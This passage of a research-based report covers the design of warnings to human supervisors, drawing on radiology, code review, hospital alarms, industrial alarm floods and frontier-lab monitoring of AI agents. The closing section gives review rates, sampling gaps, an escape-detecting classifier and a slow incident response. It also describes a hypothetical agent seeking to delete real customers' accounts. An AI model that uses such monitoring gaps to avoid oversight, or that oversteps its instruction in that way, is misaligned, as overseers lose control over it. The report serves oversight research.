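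Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message, including an all-clear on those the aid had not flagged. The all-clear was right for 180 of 190 images, or 95%, even though the aid had failed to flag a third of the cancers. A supervisor who saw only the 95% could easily stop checking unflagged cases. An organisation should leave those cases unlabelled unless it has measured how many real problems its monitor misses.

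A sensible compromise is for the warning to state what the monitor observed as fact and give a measured probability for what it inferred. It could say "The agent ran a delete command at 14:02", which the supervisor can check in the log, and add "About one in five warnings like this is true" to help the supervisor decide how seriously to take it. Patterson and Kunar didn't test this combination, and their participants were students who saw cancers far more often than radiologists do.

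### Whether showing the grounds helps

An AI that can write can explain every warning it sends. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affected the judgments of 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from the AI model GPT-5.1. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

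Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the written specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
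| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Decisions improved as participants saw more, and the improvement from explanations was statistically significant. But participants who saw more weren't better at telling good advice from bad. They followed the AI more often overall, which helped only because the AI was usually right.

If a new wording raises acceptance of true warnings by *t* percentage points and of false ones by *w* points, the share of correct responses changes by

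PPV × *t* − (1 − PPV) × *w*.

Between the first and last rows of the table, acceptance of correct advice rose by 9.6 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 8.4. Because 75% of the advice was correct, the share of correct responses rose by about 5 points (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4). The low-threshold detector in the earlier worked example had a PPV of 8%. If supervisors' acceptance of its correct and wrong warnings rose by the same amounts, their share of correct responses would fall by about 7 points.

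The formula counts both kinds of error equally. If a miss is far worse than a check, an organisation would do better to require supervisors to check every warning than to rely on persuasive wording.

When the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed, participants who could see this also followed the AI more often. Seeing a disagreement made no difference to their decisions. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed. In a real system, agreement might be a sign that the AI is right, but a message such as "three checks agree" is only informative if the checks make different mistakes.

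Other experiments also found little improvement in people's judgement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how much participants relied on the AI, or to how often they followed it when it was wrong. Participants still rated the explanations as more helpful than having none. Designers will therefore learn little about whether explanations work by asking supervisors whether they like them.

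*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at people who first chose a wrong answer and then saw the AI suggest the right one. With a text explanation, 76.7% of people with no AI experience switched to the right answer, compared with 51.1% of those with experience. But text also seemed to be the most convincing format for inexperienced people when the AI was wrong.

Evidence that the supervisor can inspect is more useful than an explanation, which usually argues for a conclusion the AI has already reached. Such evidence was more useful for the students in the simulated chemical plant who could check each container. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether they receive an explanation.

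A warning about an AI agent might therefore quote the two relevant lines of the log and link to the rest. The supervisor needs the link because the monitor chose which lines to quote, and an innocent explanation may be a few lines further down. If the monitor's checks give conflicting results, Mishra and colleagues recommend showing the conflict, explaining it and stating what it means for the system's reliability. They haven't yet tested this advice.

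### Humanlike or machinelike tone

People may like a friendly AI more but follow its advice less. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less often they changed their answers. The second experiment used moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges for a meal. Participants again preferred the humanlike voice but followed the robotic one more.

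In the third experiment, participants played a game in which each player could cooperate or not. Those who played with a humanlike agent cooperated less over time, while those who played with a robotic agent kept cooperating at a steady rate. The last experiment used a simulated self-driving car and came closest to testing a safety warning. Participants didn't consistently obey either agent.

Georgia Tech attributes the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. If that is right, a robotic tone also makes supervisors more likely to act on false warnings, so organisations shouldn't adopt one to improve supervisors' judgement.

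Small talk is still worth cutting because greetings and apologies take time to read and contain no information about the problem. A message can be short, direct and polite, such as "Please check the dose before 15:00." In the Chinese field study, politeness was associated with the success of direct suggestions.

### Private or public

A manager who hears a concern in front of others has to think about how the reply will look as well as whether the concern is right. Stumpf cites 2021 research by Isaakyan and colleagues in which managers valued employees' suggestions and concerns more when they were raised in private. The same worry about appearances could arise when an AI posts "This configuration is unsafe" in a channel the whole team reads, particularly if the supervisor wrote the configuration.

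Delivering a warning privately removes a reason for rejecting it that is unrelated to whether it is true. Private delivery adds no information, so it probably makes people more receptive to false warnings too. It also makes a true warning easier to hide, because colleagues who don't see it can't add what they know or ask later what happened. Employees who usually speak up in public may also bring about more change in the long run.

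An AI system can combine some of the advantages of both by sending the warning to the supervisor alone and keeping a record that a second person will review. The supervisor should know about the review in advance but not what the reviewer is likely to think, so that the supervisor can't simply go along with the reviewer. This arrangement is an inference from separate studies, and it doesn't suit an emergency, when everyone in danger needs the warning at once.

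### Before or after the supervisor's own look

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, varied when a detection aid appeared. As in the later study with Patterson, students with brief training searched breast images. In each condition they saw 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. The aid drew a red box around 60 of the cancers, put the box in the wrong place for 20 and missed the other 20. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images.

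When students searched each image before the boxes appeared, they missed fewer cancers overall than when the boxes were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. This is probably because a red box draws the eye and discourages people from searching elsewhere. Timing is one of the few choices in this area with evidence that it improves judgement, although the participants weren't radiologists.

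Showing the aid after the first look has a possible drawback, because the benefit depends on people taking that look seriously. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of an image the first time if they knew an aid would follow, as though they were counting on it to catch what they missed.

A designer also can't make the second step optional, because people will often skip it. In another of Kunar's experiments, students could ask to see the boxes after their own search, but they did so on only 34% of images.

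Supervisors who review flags can't search every case first, but they can look at the evidence before they see the monitor's opinion. The screen could show the log first and reveal the severity rating only after the supervisor enters a quick first judgement. This adds a few seconds per flag, so it makes no sense when the problem will become irreversible in that time.

### AI comments on code

AI code review provides the largest record of people responding to written AI warnings at work. On platforms such as GitHub, reviewers comment on a developer's proposed change before it becomes part of the project, so an AI reviewer's comment arrives while the developer is still working on the code.

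*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments, mostly from AI reviewers running on models from 2024 or earlier. Developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the kind of tool, and 60% of the human ones. They were more likely to change the code when a comment was concise, contained a code snippet or came from a review somebody had requested.

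Tools that attached each comment to the few lines it concerned also did better than tools that put one comment at the end of all the changes to a file or wrote one general comment on the whole proposal. With the latter two, developers had to work out which lines the comment referred to.

The finding about requested reviews doesn't necessarily contradict Kunar's, because the two measure different things. People who ask for a warning are probably more willing to act on it, but few people ask. A team could run the AI reviewer on every change and let developers request a second, more detailed review.

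In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied newer tools, chiefly GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. They counted 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) as useful. The best predictor of usefulness was suggested code that the developer could apply immediately. Developers were less likely to act on long and complex comments.

Developers' response to AI comments did not necessarily rise from 19% to 71% in a year, because the two studies measured it differently. Sun and colleagues checked whether the code had changed to address the comment. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person had marked the discussion as resolved or had replied that the problem was fixed. But a developer can close a discussion without repairing anything. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes the same objection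 to such figures, including one from the company Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments.

The link between suggested code and action also has more than one explanation. Problems that an AI can fix in two lines are probably simpler and more often real. A ready-made fix also saves the developer effort, but this is dangerous when the fix is wrong, as with the harmful one that OSS-Scanner proposed to curl.

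Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved. The most common reasons were that the AI's suggestion was wrong and that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. Better phrasing would not have fixed a wrong suggestion, but when the code was deliberate, the AI could have asked about it or looked for an explanation in the project's documents. Developers replied to only about 7% of unresolved comments, however, so nobody knows why they ignored most of the rest.

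### A warning rewritten

Suppose an AI agent has the job of clearing test accounts out of a company's customer database. It asks permission to delete 1,200 accounts, and a monitor notices that most of them belong to real customers. The monitor posts this message in the team's shared channel:

> Hi everyone! I hope I'm not overstepping, but I wonder whether the clean-up agent really has the right permissions? Several of my checks agree that this could be a HIGH-SEVERITY issue. It seems to fit a broader pattern of agents reading their instructions too widely, which may create risks for data integrity and customer trust.

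The message never mentions the deletion. A better version appears on the screen where the supervisor approves or refuses the request, and only the supervisor receives it:

> The clean-up agent is asking to delete 1,200 accounts. You told it to delete test accounts, but only 300 of the 1,200 are marked "test", and the other 900 have each made a payment in the past month. The monitor cannot see whether anyone has approved a wider deletion. One possible fix is to delete only the 300 accounts marked "test". The account list, your instruction and the full log are linked.

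Once the supervisor has entered a first judgement, the screen adds the monitor's own assessment:

> Possible mistake. Of the monitor's last 50 warnings about deletions, 20 were right.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the two messages against each other. The evidence for the separate changes varies in strength.

| Change | Evidence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the monitor's assessment after the supervisor's first judgement | Kunar: students who searched first missed fewer cancers | Helps judgement |
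| Gives account numbers and links instead of a theory about agents | Students in the simulated plant who could check alarms were nearly always right | Helps judgement if the supervisor opens the links |
| Removes "several of my checks agree" | Mishra and colleagues: visible agreement raised acceptance even though it didn't indicate accuracy | Removes a misleading cue |
| Admits that somebody may have approved the deletion | Cynthia and colleagues: developers often left comments unresolved because their choice was deliberate | Should help judgement, but untested |
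| States facts definitely and gives the monitor's record | Patterson and Kunar: definite wording improved detection, but they didn't test a stated record | Probably helps judgement |
| Offers a specific fix | Cynthia and colleagues: suggested code was the best predictor of a useful comment | Prompts action, right or wrong |
| Appears beside the request | Sun and colleagues: comments attached to specific lines led to more changes | Prompts action and makes checking easier |
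| States the problem instead of hinting | *Say it as it is*: managers endorsed direct suggestions more when the employee was credible or polite | Persuades, and makes the claim clear enough to check |
| Refers to the supervisor's instruction instead of criticising the permissions | Burris: managers endorsed challenges less | Persuades, and gives a standard to check against |
| Drops the greeting and apology | Georgia Tech: people followed humanlike agents less | Persuades |
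| Goes to the supervisor alone | Stumpf cites research in which managers preferred private voice | Persuades |

Now suppose the warning is false because the company has sold part of its business and the 900 customers have moved to the buyer. A private, direct and businesslike message with a ready-made fix could easily lead the supervisor to block a legitimate deletion. The line about wider approval gives the supervisor a reason to ask a colleague first, and the account list may show that all 900 customers belonged to the part the company sold.

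## Matching the number of warnings to the time available

A supervisor might need eight minutes to open the list of 900 paying customers and find out who they are. That is manageable if it is the only warning of the morning. But suppose 120 such warnings arrive every day and the supervisor has four hours for them (the numbers are invented).

A supervisor with four hours to check 120 warnings can spend eight minutes each on 30 of them. A supervisor who picks those 30 without knowing which warnings are true will miss about three-quarters of the real problems. Two minutes on each would cover all 120, but that may be too short to discover that the company has sold part of its business. After months of mostly false warnings, the supervisor may also close most of them unread, even on a day when only ten arrive.

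Too many warnings can make supervisors respond less because they run out of time, examine each warning less carefully, or learn to ignore warnings. Sending fewer warnings or adding staff should give supervisors enough time at once, and will probably make them examine warnings more carefully. Supervisors who have learned from experience to ignore warnings may keep doing so until they have seen enough true ones. The term "alarm fatigue", which means reduced response to alarms among people exposed to very many of them, can include all three problems. Nearly all the evidence comes from hospital monitors, reminders on clinicians' screens and industrial plants, not from AI-raised warnings.

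### Separating overload from indifference

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because repeated exposure makes them indifferent. They examined how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,203 drug alerts. If overload was the cause, clinicians should have accepted fewer alerts when their work was heavier or more complex, or when more of the alerts were uninformative. If repeated exposure was the cause, acceptance of a new reminder should have started high and then declined.

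Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each reminder for every additional one they received in a visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits in a year made no significant difference. Only six reminders were new enough to follow from their launch. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by then.

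If the 30% drop in acceptance with each additional reminder is causal, sending more reminders can reduce the number a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. Raising the number to five would cut acceptance to about 10%, or 0.5 per visit.

These results favour overload but don't rule out indifference. Ancker and colleagues couldn't review a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, and clinicians may have learned that repeats are seldom useful. The number of visits in a year also measures how much a clinician works, not how rushed each visit is. And clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been indifferent when the new reminders appeared. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about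 recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Experiments can separately vary causes that occur together in a clinic. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Bliss and Dunn (2000) in which people performed a demanding set of tasks three times, at increasing difficulty. They also had to react to alarms, some of them false, which came at a low, medium or high rate depending on the group. People responded less well to alarms when the main task was harder and when they had more alarms to handle. Most also adjusted their response rate to the alarms' reliability, as in the probability matching described earlier. Workload and mistrust can therefore both make the same person respond less.

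Weibull and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly mistrust can form and fade. In a simulator, 80 drivers received three warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. Drivers whose first warning was false delayed the next real emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for those whose first warning was true. By the third warning, each group had received one true and one false warning, and the difference had disappeared. Both groups had the same driving to do, so lack of time can't explain the gap. But three warnings in half an hour are a poor guide to how someone who has closed thousands of warnings would regain trust.

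### What happens to alarms in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors at the 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms warning of abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

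A true alarm may still need no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Only 5% to 13% of monitor alarms lead to a clinical response, according to figures collected in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues, 2023).

The share was lower still at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where researchers analysed video of 38 nurses. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that almost all of the 11,745 alarms correctly reflected the child's condition, but only 50 (0.4%) were critical. Nurses responded to those 50 in about a minute on average, while half of all alarms went unanswered for 10.4 minutes or longer.

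Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* lists factors associated with faster responses in the Philadelphia study. Nurses with only one patient responded faster, which suggests that time matters. Nurses with less than a year's experience and those who had already answered an alarm that needed action were also faster, which suggests that learning matters too. Nurses also responded faster early in a shift, before they had become tired or heard many alarms. Because nobody assigned nurses to these conditions, the study can't measure each cause separately.

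The most detailed evidence on how nurses choose which alarms to answer comes from Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*. They studied a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms, where nurses often can't see the infants and receive critical alarms on handheld devices. Cameras recorded the doors of ten infants' rooms for about 2,400 hours, and nearly 6,000 critical alarms sounded in that time. When no nurse was in the room, one came in within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms, and the median time for these responses was 55 seconds.

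Nurses were selective about which alarms they answered. The odds of a response were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms than for low-blood-oxygen alarms. The odds rose 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses responded more to infants with acute conditions such as sepsis and less to those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms seldom need action. In a survey of 56 nurses on the unit, most said they checked the handheld device and other information, such as the infant's background, before deciding whether to respond. Many looked at the waveform on a screen elsewhere in the unit.

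The 26% doesn't measure neglect, because a nurse who looked at the waveform in the corridor and saw the infant recover would count as not responding. The median oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so many ended before anyone could have reached the room. Joshi and colleagues didn't establish which of the ignored alarms needed a visit. The nurses had a quick way to check an alarm, which a reviewer who sees only a severity label lacks.

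### Is alarm fatigue a useful idea?

Ancker and colleagues object that people routinely blame alert fatigue for high override rates without defining it well. Researchers have counted slow responses, irritation and noise as signs of it. Lewandowska and colleagues gave 400 Polish intensive care nurses a questionnaire scored from 8 to 44, and the average score was 25.8. Nearly 23% of the nurses said that repeated alarms usually or always made them indifferent, and almost 40% said the alarms made them impatient. Training, shift length and type of unit together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The survey didn't record how the nurses responded to actual alarms.

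A person's questionnaire answers can also conflict with their response log. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant reported no fatigue because staff didn't rely on the alerts at all. That could be an extreme case of fatigue if judged by behaviour. The Dutch nurses went to only a quarter of critical alarms but didn't feel they received more than they could handle.

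Alarm fatigue can become a circular explanation. After a monitored patient died in a US hospital in 2010, federal investigators took the nurses' failure to recall hearing low heart rate alarms as a sign of alarm fatigue, then said that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. That explanation doesn't distinguish nurses who were too busy from nurses who had stopped noticing the sound.

Defenders of the idea can reply that people often respond less as their load rises, whatever the effect is called. Clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more. In a trial of public health messages that Ancker and colleagues cite, each additional message per week cut the odds that people remembered a message's content by 41%. These findings are a good reason to keep studying the problem. But an auditor should measure responses directly and record which warnings were true, because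 most dismissals may be correct, as they were in Seoul.

### Depleted managers and the concerns they hear

A supervisor can have time for a concern and still give it little thought. Li (2017), in *When Are They More Likely to Listen?*, tested whether this happens when earlier effort has depleted managers' self-control, leaving them less able to concentrate and resist easy choices. Li expected depleted managers to dismiss concerns because concerns often imply criticism and take work to assess.

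In a field study, 62 managers in China reported on 205 occasions over ten workdays when an employee had spoken up. They also rated their own depletion, using statements such as "I feel drained". Their endorsement of what the employee said was 0.17 points lower for each additional point on the six-point depletion scale. But managers rated their depletion when they filled in the survey, not when they heard the concern, so a tiresome suggestion could have caused both the depletion and the low endorsement.

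The experiment avoided that problem. Li asked 198 managers in Brazil to describe their workday in Portuguese. Half had to do so without using the letters N and O, which is hard, and half without X and Z, which is easy. They then imagined that they ran a small airline and had announced a new route plan. A maintenance specialist told them privately that the plan left too little time for maintenance. Some managers learned that the specialist had a master's degree from MIT and more than 15 years' experience. Others learned that he was 24 and had been in the job for about a year.

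The managers who had done the hard writing task reported putting one point less effort into considering the concern, on a seven-point scale, and endorsed it 0.33 points less. When the junior specialist raised the concern, each point of lost effort was associated with a 0.40-point drop in endorsement, but effort made no significant difference when the expert raised it.

If the same holds for AI, a new monitor with no reputation will have the most trouble getting its warnings endorsed when the supervisor is worn out. A supervisor may endorse a warning from a monitor with a strong reputation after hardly thinking about it, though Li's experiment didn't test whether that extends to unsound concerns.

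The theory behind the experiment is also weaker than it first appeared. In 2016, 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants jointly repeated a standard test of depletion and found an effect close to zero. Li's writing task differed from that test, and the finding that less effort led to less endorsement doesn't depend on why effort fell. Still, an organisation would have better evidence for limiting the number of concerns a manager must assess than for guessing when the manager is depleted.

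### Alarm floods

Hospital alarms are frequent all day, but in an industrial plant a single fault can set off hundreds within minutes. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the printer that logged alarms fell more than two hours behind events.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 became the standard example. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, described it in *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997). That morning, a lightning storm disrupted the plant. Operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe there. About five hours after the storm began, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

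In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system gave 87% of its alarms high priority, so the priority labels were little help in choosing among them. The control room also had no display showing an overview of the process. Acknowledging alarms took up the time the operators needed to work out where the liquid was going, so reading each alarm more carefully could not have solved the problem.

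The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The guide gives limits for the average number of alarms one operator receives in steady operation.

| Average rate for one operator | Judgement in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| More than one per minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
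| One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |

The guide treats fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2, first published in 2009, uses similar figures: about 150 alarms per operator per day is likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. It counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and alarms at Milford Haven came at about 25 times that rate.

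These limits are based on experience and judgement. EEMUA 191 drew on a survey of British plants that Bransby and Jenkinson did for the Health and Safety Executive, which included control-room visits and operator questionnaires. ISA-18.2 then adopted similar numbers. The limits were not derived from experiments that raised the alarm rate until operators began to fail, so they are more useful for detecting trouble than for guaranteeing safety.

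Hospitals often exceed these rates. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. The two larger departments had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour, about three times the rate classed as very likely acceptable in EEMUA 191. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose electrode, which take less thought than an alarm for a failing pump.

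The work each warning requires matters as much as the count. If *n* warnings arrive per hour and each takes *m* minutes, they fill *nm*/60 of the supervisor's time. Six AI-raised warnings an hour would meet the EEMUA limit, but at eight minutes each they would take 80% of the hour. Bursts matter too, even when the average rate is manageable. A supervisor who can handle 30 warnings spread over a day may be unable to handle them if 20 arrive in the first ten minutes.

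### Removing and delaying warnings

An organisation with too many warnings can remove some, delay them, group them, rank them or send them to somebody else. These remedies are worth trying roughly in that order, because removing a useless warning saves everybody work, while reassigning it only moves the work. Any of them can hide a real problem.

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) tested removing alarms in a simulated ward. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins while doing other jobs, such as phoning the pharmacy. Half of them faced 18 alarms at the monitor's default settings, and the other half faced 11 because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action.

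Participants dealt with 68.9% of alarms at the default settings and 86.7% after the removal. They also made fewer errors, rated their workload lower and were more satisfied with the experience of giving care (3.8 against 2.6 out of 5). Across all participants, those who reported a higher workload dealt with a smaller share of alarms (correlation −0.54).

The fall in errors, from 9.5% to 2.6% of the alarms answered, is better evidence that removing alarms helped than the rise in the percentage answered. Participants answered about 12 of 18 alarms in the first group, which used the default settings, and between nine and ten of 11 in the second. Eight alarms needed action in each group, so people in the first group could have answered all eight and still ignored a third of the total.

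The same arithmetic applies to a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose there were 100 alerts and pharmacists accepted seven. If the hospital had retired 50 that they always overrode, they would have accepted seven of the remaining 50, and the override rate would have been 86% without any change in their behaviour. An auditor should therefore count how many true warnings people act on before and after alerts are retired. In one project cited by Lewandowska and colleagues, nurses' fatigue scores did not fall even though there were fewer alarms.

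Hospitals often leave it to nurses to remove alarms by adjusting the limits for each patient. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive care nurses to perform 40 common tasks on a monitor. Only two of the tasks were completed by all 30 nurses, and half the nurses couldn't change the lower limit for blood pressure. A supervisor who has to search through five levels of menus for a setting may put up with the false alarms or turn off every alarm.

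Switching off a whole type of alarm is risky even when most of its alarms are false. Drew and colleagues found that 88.8% of alarms across six types of rhythm alarm were false, but about 1,400 of them in the month were true, including about 12 for ventricular tachycardia that lasted long enough to warrant treatment.

A more selective method quietens only the alarms that a person already expects. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that muted an alarm's sound and dimmed its signal if an eye tracker showed that a student had been watching the reading before it set off the alarm. The 24 students who tested the system preferred it to ordinary alarms, but it didn't significantly improve their control of a simulated water tank. The system also can't detect whether someone has understood a reading, so it could quieten an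 alarm for a person who had looked but failed to see the danger.

Delaying each warning briefly filters out those about problems that resolve by themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those. But an alarm may also be short because a nurse intervened. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, though the monitor's records didn't show whether staff had adjusted the infant's oxygen or position.

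How much harm a delay does depends on how fast the problem develops. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking low-oxygen episodes of more than a minute in very premature infants to later disability and death. Nurses in their unit who responded took a median of 55 seconds, and a further 30-second delay would raise that to 85 seconds. A monitor for AI agents could safely wait to see whether a stalled task recovers, but the same wait before a warning about a mass deletion could make the warning useless.

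### Grouping, ranking and reassigning them

Grouping combines warnings that have the same cause. Herdt and colleagues describe research in which two main alarms could have represented a three-day industrial alarm flood. Another method cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80%. These figures measure the reduction in alarms, not whether operators found the fault sooner. If a second, unrelated fault sets off alarms in the same group, the operator may never see it.

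Repeats are the simplest warnings to group. In Ancker and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the reminders a clinician received, and nearly a third of the drug alerts, were repeats for the same patient within a year. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats. But they accepted about 12% of repeated reminders that they had at first overridden, perhaps because the first reminder for a vaccine, for example, came during an urgent visit and the next came during a check-up. A rule that silenced every repeat after one override would have kept clinicians from seeing the reminders they later accepted.

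Ranking keeps every warning but shows people which to answer first. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms per hour added less than a second to the median time for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others, so staff seem to have protected the most urgent alarms by letting the rest wait. But part of the gap arises because severe alarms sound until someone confirms them, whereas the others stop if the patient's readings return to normal. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which alarms were true.

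The protection fails if too many warnings get the top rank, as at Milford Haven. A common industry target is to give high priority to only about 5% of alarms. People may also ignore everything below the top rank. Most of the Dutch nurses said they didn't usually respond to lower-priority alarms, yet they wanted to keep them, perhaps because a run of minor alarms helped them judge the next critical one. A silent list of minor alarms would still give them that history.

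Reassigning a warning sends it to someone who has time. About half of the Dutch nurses wanted their alarms to go to a partner nurse while they were giving care or preparing medicine. Nurses rarely told their partner that they were about to be busy, and not knowing whether the partner was responding caused stress. Joshi and colleagues recommend better coordination but didn't test it.

Who receives a warning may also affect the response. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2%, a gap that remained after adjustment for how ill their patients were. The records don't show which group was right more often. A partner who doesn't know the patient may lack the background that made the first nurse's choices sensible.

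Sending a warning to more people can result in nobody acting on it. In the Swedish departments, almost everyone interviewed thought that the whole team was responsible for alarms. One physician said that when the nurse is away, the others may not react because each thinks the alarm is somebody else's problem. It would be safer to keep the first supervisor responsible for a reassigned warning until a named second supervisor accepts it.

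## Selecting which flags about AI agents reach a person

An AI company's monitors raise far more flags than its staff could review, so software chooses the few cases that people see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50. A transcript is the record of an agent's messages, its actions and their results. If each flagged transcript took five minutes to read, reading them all would take 208 people working full time.

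### The route from monitor to reviewer

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on security, summarises the company's own account of how flags reach a person. Claude models scan transcripts after the agent has acted and flag those that look harmful. A second automated stage removes apparent false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers who work on keeping AI systems under control. The researchers read the cases with the help of AI summaries.

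The monitors scan all of the traffic in one category but only 0.02% in another. According to the blog post, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Some behaviour is too urgent for ordinary review, which almost always happens within a week of the transcript. That is soon enough to learn about an agent's habits but too late to stop a deletion. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

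Even a quick review may not lead to quick action. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

### Where the figures come from

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' monitors and wants governments to require more disclosure. For Anthropic, they take the flag count and a rate of one or two flags per 1,000 transcripts from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the count of about 50 reviews from its August risk report.

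Together, these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review at most one in a million. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The two documents may also describe different months, since the risk report covers February to July 2026 and other figures on the *Measurements* page are for August.

The OpenAI figure is less direct because Pistillo and colleagues inferred it from the company's March 2026 account of how it monitors its coding agents. They estimate that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' work sessions for review, or 10 to 100 per million. That appears to be at least ten times Anthropic's share, but it doesn't show that OpenAI watches its agents more closely, because OpenAI's figure covers escalated coding sessions and Anthropic's covers reviewed transcripts of many kinds.

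Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which would let them examine the flags directly.

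### How losses add up

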